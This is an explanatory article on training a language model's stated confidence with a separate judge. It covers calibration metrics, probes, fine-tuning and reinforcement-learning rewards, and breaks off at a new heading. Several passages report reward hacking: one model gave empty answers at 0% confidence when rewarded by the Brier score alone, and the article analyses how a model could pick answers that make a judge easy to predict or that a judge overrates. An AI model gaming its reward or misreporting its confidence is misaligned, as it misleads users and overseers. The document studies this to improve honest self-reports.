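# Training a model's self-reports with a separate judge of its reliability: how it is done and how it goes wrong

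## What it means to train a model's self-reports with a judge

A self-report is anything a language model states about its own answer or state, such as "I am 70% sure" or "I retract that claim". People use self-reports to decide which answers to check, but the reports are often poor, usually because they express too much confidence. Some developers therefore train the model to give better reports using a judge, a second system that estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The judge may be another language model or a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations.

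### One answer, followed through

Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened. The model answers "1859" and adds that it is 95% sure. The canal actually opened in 1869; digging began in 1859. A judge gives the answer a score of 0.4, estimating that answers like this one are right 40% of the time. Training then adjusts the model so that it states a confidence closer to 40% on this question, and ideally on similar ones. This procedure changes only the model's stated confidence and does not correct the date.

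The judge learned to produce that 0.4 from the labels of a grader, which can be an answer key, a person or a stronger model. The developer collects thousands of the model's answers, the grader marks each one right or wrong, and the developer trains the judge to predict the marks. The judge then scores new answers, including ones no grader has seen, and the developer uses each score as the target for the model's stated confidence. An early mistake can pass from grader to judge to model to user. If the grader marks a common myth as correct, the judge learns to score the myth highly and the model learns to state it with confidence. A developer can test the result with a held-out judge, which is a second judge used only for testing and not for training.

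Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York, with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. Their judge scored the answer at 0.665, so they replaced 85 with 66 wherever it appeared in the model's text and changed nothing else. They used ten thousand texts edited this way as training data. A confidence of 66 is still far too high for a wrong answer. The judge estimates reliability without access to the correct answer, so training on its scores can only make the model's stated confidence as accurate as those estimates.

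Their judge was a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers and at each word position, and such a list is a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict something from hidden states, in this case whether the answer is correct. The simplest design multiplies every number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

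p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. Training the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high for answers the grader marked right and low for the others. The model itself does not change at this stage. Xi and colleagues read the hidden state at the last position before the final answer, after the model had finished reasoning. They used a larger language model as the grader and checked 700 of its marks by hand.

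A judge gives a graded score to any answer it can read. An answer key alone could also supply training targets, but it marks each answer only 1 or 0, and most of what people ask a model has no key.

### Measuring stated confidence

The usefulness of a model's stated confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the stated confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, as the ten answers in the table show. Six are right and four are wrong, and the Suez answer is number 7. The last three columns give the confidence that three different models might state for each answer.

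| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 6 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
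| Calibration gap | | +0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The calibration gap is the mean stated confidence minus the share of right answers. Model A's stated confidence is always 0.95 and its share of right answers is 0.60, so its gap is +0.35. A positive gap means overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, so lower is better. Each of Model A's six right answers adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the total, and each of its four wrong answers adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 3.625, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.36.

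Model B assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Model B scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Model C is also calibrated, since four of its five answers at 80% are right and two of its five at 40% are right. These answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so Model C's AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

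The calibration gap can be zero even when a model is more confident in its less accurate answers. If Model C's confidence figures were swapped, to 40% on its first five answers and 80% on its last five, the average would still be 60% and the gap would still be zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) detects this problem. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The swapped figures are off by 0.4 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.40.

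The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together, and it has a further property that makes it useful as a training signal. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the model states, and it is zero when p equals q. The model therefore gets its best average score by stating the true chance, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If answers like the Suez one are right four times in ten, stating 0.95 gives an average score of 0.54 and stating 0.40 gives 0.24. But models with different faults can get the same Brier score. If all of Model C's figures were raised by twenty percentage points, to 100% and 60%, its score would worsen to 0.24, the same as Model B's, although its ranking would be as good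 as before.

The two properties also separate in real models. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then let it try. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its stated probability of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. Its ratings still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The selection rule probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because choosing problems that a model rates highly favors those it overestimates. The ranking was still useful, since a mathematician with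 limited computing time could have used it to choose which conjectures to try first.

### Why developers want a judge

How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted depends on the model and the task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The best Brier score was 0.103 and the worst was 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. In question-answering tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while an Anthropic model was close to calibrated on the plain version of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence also varied by task. When it had to spot AI-generated portraits, its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by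 only 0.1 percentage points, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

One explanation for the poor cases is that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only then were offered the choice of showing the answer to a user or replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that do not reason at length before answering, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities the same models assigned to the answer options, so stated confidence left out available evidence about correctness.

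Probes provide similar evidence. On four sets of factual questions and two models, Xi and colleagues found that their probe beat the stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026), which trains models on a probe's scores, reports probes with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of eight models, while the average stated confidence was roughly 95 to 99%. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model that reported being confident on 97.5% of mathematics problems. The researchers used a probe to flag answers that were confident and wrong, and adjusted the model's activations only on those answers as it wrote its verdict. This changed 82% of the mistaken reports of confidence to "no", but also changed 11% of the justified ones.

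*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows more exactly what a probe can add. The team studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, such as which stadium will host a football match. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The team recorded its hidden states as it reasoned and trained probes on them to predict whether the forecast would prove correct. On 3,020 forecasts, the chosen probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probability. The model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high at the upper end. Forecasts it gave at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true only 44% of the time.

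On these questions, the probe and the model's stated probability separated good forecasts from bad ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's probabilities were better calibrated, but probes of another design remained persistently overconfident even though they ranked forecasts well.

The advantage also shrank on other news sources. The probe's ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on questions from Sky Sports, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera. These are reductions of between a fifth and a third, compared with about half on the original source, and the probe's own error on Al Jazeera was three times its error on that source. Results were more favourable on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102, and the probes also ranked forecasts better. After the team removed cases in which the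 reasoning text had already revealed the answer or a probability, the gain in ranking held up only for GLM-4.5-Air.

If the model's confidence figures are mainly wrong in scale, a simpler fix is to leave the model alone and rescale them, reading every 93% as 70%. Xi and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B. A rescaling fitted to one set of trivia questions reduced the ECE on that set from 0.178 to 0.013, as good as the probe's. On three other sets, the same rescaling gave an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe, fitted to the same trivia, stayed between 0.014 and 0.078. Rescaling corrects the average error on familiar questions, but it goes wrong when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. The best argument for building a probe is that it can respond to each question separately.

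### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) uses geometry to investigate why, if hidden states carry a usable estimate of correctness, that estimate fails to reach the model's words. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. Together the weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state in that direction raises the probe's output. Two directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

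Miao and Ungar studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the true share at 0.80. Because the probe reads the hidden state this early, it estimates how well the model does on a question, and its output is the same for every answer to that question. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model states when a prompt asks only for a rating, not a solution. Both probes worked, and the cosine between their directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. This suggests that the signal that predicts accuracy is nearly unrelated to the one that predicts stated confidence.

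The confidence and accuracy directions were less aligned when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction differently, as the average hidden state when confidence or accuracy was high minus the average when it was low. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model also had to solve the problem, which means the direction of higher stated confidence pointed towards lower accuracy.

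However, a probe's direction can depend on the wording of the prompt, which weakens it as evidence. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two directions taken with the same prompt wording from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. That paper studied a different concept, but Miao and Ungar also took their accuracy and confidence directions from different prompts, so the wording could explain part of the separation between them. Another of their checks partly answers this concern. Using matched hidden states, they removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power.

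They then used the first signal to correct the second. The accuracy probe set a target for each question, and they added just enough of the confidence direction to the model's hidden states to bring the stated figure to that target. On a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. These results use the average of 50 stated figures per question, so any single figure may be further off. The intervention needs access to the model's internals and has to run every time the model generates text. Training the model to state the probe's figure unaided would remove both requirements, and Sarfati and colleagues call this a natural next step. They also ask whether such training would sharpen or degrade the internal signal, which their data can't show.

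Miao and Ungar's conclusion that the model has the knowledge and only fails to report it is stronger than the wider evidence supports. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared a hidden-state direction with the answer options that 12 models favoured. The direction did worse in all 36 combinations of model and test on three tests of general knowledge, but it did better in 11 of the 12 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to signals available from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. In the small models tested in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt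 alone. That paper's explanation is that whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the world, and a model need not represent that relation anywhere.

These findings are compatible with the success of probes against stated confidence, because they come from a harder test. A probe can easily beat the stated confidence of a model that reports being 95% sure of everything, yet add little to what an observer could work out from the question and the model's answer probabilities. A probe's lead over stated confidence therefore does not settle whether the hidden state gives privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same text lacks. That lead may still be enough for a developer who only wants better-calibrated figures.

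Training on a judge's scores brings three risks. First, the judge may be wrong under distribution shift, when the cases it is used on differ from those it learned from. A score of 0.4 may then stop meaning four in ten. This happened when the probe of Xi and colleagues was applied to mathematics problems, where its scores kept their ranking but were no longer calibrated. Second, the model may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of reporting accurately. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Third, the model may learn to predict the judge's verdict from other cues, such as the topic of the question, instead of giving a grounded report, which is caused by the state it describes and changes when that state changes.

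## Choosing how the judge's verdict reaches the model

A developer with a judge must decide how its scores will affect the model. The simplest option is to run the judge alongside the model and use each score to choose the report's wording. The developer can instead fine-tune the model to state the score on its own, or use the score as a reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If a grader can check every training answer, the developer can also skip the judge and score the reports against the grader's results. The Suez question shows how these designs differ. The model answered "1859" with 95% confidence, and the judge's score was 0.4.

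### Letting the judge choose the words

In *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind for BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that answered only 4.8% of trivia questions correctly but often sounded confident. They trained a judge on the chatbot's hidden states, using 50,000 trivia questions and an automatic grader that looked for an accepted answer in each reply. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to admit ignorance, hedge or answer confidently, depending on which of three control codes it was given. The chatbot drafted a reply, the judge scored it, and the score determined which code the chatbot used to rewrite the draft.

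The team chose the cut-off for confident wording that made confident answers right most often on a tuning set. That cut-off was 0.375, so the chatbot would state flatly that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, an answer scored at 0.4. For a chatbot that is right one time in twenty, an answer with a 40% chance of being right is among its best. With a cut-off of 0.8, the user would instead read something like "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1859".

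The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mainly because the chatbot sounded confident much less often. On 3,793 test questions, the original chatbot gave 1,062 confident answers, of which about 145 were right. The controlled version gave 72, of which 28 were right. It therefore no longer sounded confident on most of the questions that the original had answered both confidently and correctly.

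Rewording can also make a correct answer wrong. An earlier version followed the control code without seeing the draft, and when it was told to sound confident, only 57% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Showing it the draft raised this to 88%.

Mielke and colleagues also tried judges with less information. One used only the hidden states from the question, and another was BERT, a separate language model that saw only the words. Their expected calibration errors were 0.006 and 0.016, against 0.018 for the full judge. On a measure that also reflects discrimination, BERT matched the full judge and the question-only judge was somewhat worse. The chatbot's new caution may therefore have depended mostly on which kinds of question it tended to get wrong, and an outside observer could learn that too.

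More recent methods adjust the model's hidden states instead of asking for a rewrite, as Li and colleagues did when their probe flagged confident errors. If the judge stays attached, a probe can give a running estimate. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe gives one at every stage of the reasoning, before the model commits to an answer, and adds no text to the output. But the developer must run the judge on every answer, and the report contains no information about the model's state beyond what the judge detects.

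### Fine-tuning the model to state the score

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer prepares texts and adjusts the model's weights so that the model is more likely to produce them. For the Suez question, the text would contain the answer "1859" followed by "40%". After training, the developer can remove the judge, and the model has to produce suitable figures for questions that no judge has scored.

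In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to many types of arithmetic problem by fine-tuning it with its average accuracy on similar questions as the target. GPT-3 finds different arithmetic problems difficult than people do, so it could not have succeeded by copying human expressions of doubt. Its stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on new types of problem, and simple cues such as the size of the numbers did not explain the result. The researchers also warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated individual without sharing that individual's beliefs. They thought this unlikely in GPT-3's case, partly because of tentative evidence that its internal representations already separated right answers from wrong ones before fine-tuning.

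A group average is a crude target. If the model gets 60% of questions about opening dates right, the answers "1859" and "1869" both get a target of 60%. A judge can give them different targets. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* does this with probe-targeted fine-tuning, which trains a linear probe on the model's hidden states and uses the probe's output for each answer as the confidence the model should state.

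The method trains the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to some of them. In the attention layers, which move information between word positions, it changes the key and output projections but not the query and value projections. In the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, it changes all three projections. The final layer, which converts hidden states into words, stays the same, so any change in stated confidence must come from a change in the hidden states that reach it.

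The study covered eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used trivia, school mathematics and science questions. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Across six random seeds, AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B, with spreads of 0.011 to 0.022.

In a 70-billion-parameter model, two-stage training closed 66% of the gap between stated confidence and the probe, reaching an AUROC of 0.797. This result uses the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence figures, not the figure it wrote. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "90%" and 0.4 to "40%", then writes "90%". Software that weights each figure by its probability gets an average of 70%, but a user sees only 90%.

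The signal carried over to two sets of factual questions not used in training, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. AUROC measures only ranking. The study's ECE of 0.042 was computed from confidence scores rescaled after training, so it does not show that the model's own scores were calibrated.

A recovery of 115% would be impossible if the model copied the probe exactly. The percentage compares how well two sets of scores rank answers, however, and a trained model can rank them better than the probe that supplied its targets. If the percentage counts AUROC above the chance level of 0.5, a probe at 0.76 and a model at 0.80 give 0.30/0.26, or 115%. There are several possible causes:

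- The probe computes a single weighted sum and makes partly random errors. The model fits thousands of the probe's scores at once, which can average out some of those errors.
- The model can combine information from layers and word positions that the probe does not read.
- Fine-tuning may have changed some answers, and the new ones may be easier to rank.
- Chance probably contributes. With a probe at 0.76, a difference of 0.02 in the model's AUROC, about the spread between seeds, moves the percentage by eight points.

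None of these requires the trained model's reports to be grounded.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) objects that fine-tuned confidence can only be as good as its targets, and that a calibrated probe does not guarantee calibrated reports. Recoveries above 100% suggest that the quality of the targets does not strictly limit ranking. The objection about calibration is stronger, because ordinary fine-tuning ignores the distance between numbers. When the target is 40%, it penalizes probability on "95" exactly as much as probability on "41". If a judge scores half of a group of indistinguishable answers at 0.2 and the other half at 0.6, the model learns to say 20% or 60% at random. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this randomness adds its variance to the expected Brier penalty, which here makes the penalty 0.04 higher than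 if the model always said 40%.

The choice of training examples matters too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state the share of ten sampled answers that were right. The preregistered procedure failed. Removing a filter on the training examples then produced a strong positive result, which needs a new test.

Fine-tuning on confidence figures can also change how a model solves problems. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), models that had learned to state their confidence began to write longer solutions, with phrases such as "let me double-check", when their confidence was low, although the training had given no guidance on reasoning. The change seems to have helped accuracy here, but a probe fitted before fine-tuning may then be applied to answers unlike those it was fitted on.

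### Turning the score into a reward

With reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't need to write a target text, so this design suits reports with no single correct wording, such as a retraction or a request for help. The model answers and states a confidence q, the judge gives the answer a score J, and a simple reward is −(q − J)². If the judge scores the Suez answer at 40%, stating 95% earns −0.30 and stating 40% earns 0. The best confidence to state is the same as in fine-tuning, but the model finds it by trial and error. In reinforcement learning from feature rewards, the reward comes directly from a probe on the model's hidden states.

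A judge's faults now affect everything the model tries. Many developers already train with reward models, which are language models that score responses by how much people would like them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that earlier researchers found these models favor responses that state high confidence, and proposed two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.326 with PPO-M and 0.361 with PPO-C, compared with 0.346 for the model without training.

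LACIE, another method, trains the model to word its answers so that a simulated listener judges it confident when the answer is right and unconfident when it is wrong. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LACIE reduced average ECE only modestly in three models, for example from 0.277 to 0.239 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both sets of results come from researchers who were proposing a rival method.

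*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* uses the model's own judgments of its performance instead. During training, it refines the ranking of responses based on how good those self-judgments are, and it reports gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

### Scoring reports against checked answers

A developer who can check every training answer can train the model on the results directly, without a judge. Each result is only a 1 or a 0, but under a proper scoring rule the model scores best on average by stating the true chance that its answer is correct. Training on many checked answers can therefore do the averaging that the judge would have done.

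ConfTuner does this without reinforcement learning. It looks at the probability the model assigns to every possible figure from 0 to 100 and computes the average Brier penalty:

loss = Σ πᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here πᵢ is the probability of stating i%, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model gives "95" a probability of 0.8 and "40" a probability of 0.2. Since the Suez answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.9025 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.754, and moving probability from 95 to 40 lowers it. Unlike the ordinary fine-tuning loss, this one accounts for numerical distance. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure nearest the true chance of being right.

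They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, and its average ECE across HotpotQA and four unfamiliar sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.631 to 0.421 on HotpotQA, and its ECE on school mathematics stayed at 0.130.

Rewarding Doubt uses reinforcement learning with a logarithmic score. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Before rescaling, the reward is ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong, where q is that confidence expressed as a probability. A 9 on the wrong Suez date therefore gives a reward of ln 0.1 = −2.30, while a 4 gives −0.51. Bani-Harouni and colleagues first let the model answer, then hold that answer fixed and train only the confidence figure, so the model cannot improve its reward by giving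 a different answer.

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, trains the answer and the report together. Its inventors, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

### Why a Brier reward alone favors wrong answers

The extra point for a right answer is essential when training can change the answer. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the stated confidence. Without the extra point, the expected reward is the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty with its sign reversed:

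−(p − q)² − p(1 − p)

If the report is accurate, q equals p and the reward is −p(1 − p). For the Suez answer this is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. If the model answers "banana" and states 0%, p and q are both 0, so the reward is 0, the highest possible. A model with any doubt about its best answer therefore gets a higher reward for an answer that is certainly wrong.

Adding a point for correctness adds p to the expected reward. Under an accurate report, the total becomes

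p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and accurately reporting the chance that it is correct. "1859" now has an expected score of 0.16, and "banana" still has an expected score of 0.

Not every proper scoring rule works with a one-point bonus. The table gives the expected reward under an accurate report.

| Chance the answer is right | Brier only | Brier plus correctness | Logarithmic plus correctness |
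|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, any answer less than about 65% likely to be right earns less on average than a deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues show that, at every stated confidence q, the bonus must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is always enough. Rewarding Doubt avoids the problem by holding the model's answers fixed.

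Models do exploit these rewards. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded it with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0. In a guessing game with five options, rewarding correctness plus the logarithmic score had the same effect, while RLCR's reward kept accuracy at 34.4%. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for RLCR, so models don't always act on the incentive to answer wrongly.

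Training Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with correctness training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, which is the RLCR formula rearranged. In its tests, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

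The same approach works for reports in words. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while it reasons. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Ignoring a separate penalty for repeated markers, using one raises the expected reward when 3.5p exceeds 5p − 2(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This is true when p is below 57%. On the Suez question, the marker would raise the expected reward from 0.8 to 1.4. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%.

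### Answers that make the judge easy to predict

A judge brings back a version of the "banana" problem. Suppose the reward is −(q − J)² and training can change both the answer and the report. The model has to state q without seeing J. For a given answer, let m be the average score the judge would give, as far as the model can tell, and v the variance around that average. The expected reward is

−(q − m)² − v

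The best report is m, which makes the expected reward −v. The model can then increase its expected reward only by choosing answers with a smaller v, whose scores are easier to predict. If the judge's score for "1859" is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the best expected reward is −0.04. If the judge reliably gives nonsense a score of 0.01, answering "banana" and reporting 1% gets the higher reward of 0.

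A single round of supervised fine-tuning doesn't create this incentive, because the answers are fixed before training starts. The incentive appears when the developer repeatedly collects new answers, keeps those whose stated confidence is closest to the judge's score, and trains on them. Each round then favors answers whose scores are easy to predict, even though no one wrote a reward for predictability.

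Rewarding correctness as well does not fully solve the problem if the judge also decides what counts as correct. Putting the judge's score in place of the true chance in RLCR's expected reward gives

J² − (q − J)²

The second term still favors a report that matches the judge. The first favors any answer with a high score, whether the answer is right or just a kind the judge overrates. For the Suez question, if a more persuasive defense of 1859 raised the score from 0.4 to 0.8, the best available reward would rise from 0.16 to 0.64.

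Developers can apply the reward for the report only to the words of the report, as Rewarding Doubt does. Damani and colleagues tried this with the Brier score, and accuracy stayed at 62.0% instead of collapsing. But the reports were worse than RLCR's, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69. Training the report can also still affect the answer indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

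### Getting the model to use the whole scale

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model gives. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before training, three models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also proved that the push towards any figure is proportional to the model's probability of giving it. If the model answers the Suez question with "95" with probability 0.99 and "40" with probability 0.01, the push towards 40 is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the two figures were equally likely.

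Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. The model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. Damani and colleagues' results fit this account. On HotpotQA, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 when training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.23 when it started from Qwen3-8B.

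Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of supervised fine-tuning first. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's confidence target is halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model gave the right Suez date in 20 of 50 attempts, "1859" would get a target of 20% and "1869" a target of 70%, which still average 40% over all attempts. They include equal numbers of examples for each target. For wrong answers, they train the model on the confidence figure but not the reasoning. This stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

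Fan and colleagues use two special words, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model state a number. The model's confidence is the probability of the high-confidence word divided by the sum of both words' probabilities. If the two probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 3, the confidence is 40%. This figure varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly. On mathematics and programming problems, the method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared. But users cannot read the confidence in the text and need software to extract the two probabilities.

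### What decides the choice

When a grader can easily check answers, scoring reports against those checks is usually better because it keeps the judge's errors out of training. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a separate 7-billion-parameter judge that scored the answers of a model trained only for correctness. The two performed similarly, with ECEs of 0.03 for RLCR and 0.07 for the judge, and AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.66. On six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58, although its ECE was still 0.21. In mathematics, the judge ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. ConfTuner is simpler if the developer only wants better confidence figures, while RLCR suits a developer already using reinforcement learning to improve the answers.

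This preference can reverse when answers are hard to check. The HotpotQA run used 20,000 questions with 32 responses to each, or 640,000 answers. A program can quickly compare these with a key, but an expert who spent a minute on each would need more than 10,000 hours. Marking 5,000 answers to train a judge would take about 83 hours, and the judge could then score as many more as the developer wanted. Some answers, such as forecasts of events that have not happened yet, can't be checked in time. In these cases, supervised fine-tuning on the judge's scores is the more cautious choice, because the developer can inspect the targets and keep the answers fixed. A reward from the judge makes more sense when the desired report has no fixed wording, but the developer then needs to monitor the answers more closely.

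The kind of judge a developer can use depends on access to the model's hidden states. A developer who owns the model or works with open weights can train a probe, which takes little compute to run and can stay attached while the model is in use. Without that access, the judge has to work from text, as BERT did for BlenderBot. If a company offers no way to train its model, an outsider can only attach an estimate of reliability to the model's answers. Li, Wu and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with ConfTuner, but one model's estimate of another's reliability is not a self-report.

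## Building the judge and finding out what it measures

Each step in building a judge, from collecting the model's answers to testing the result, can leave it measuring something other than correctness.

### Collecting and grading the answers

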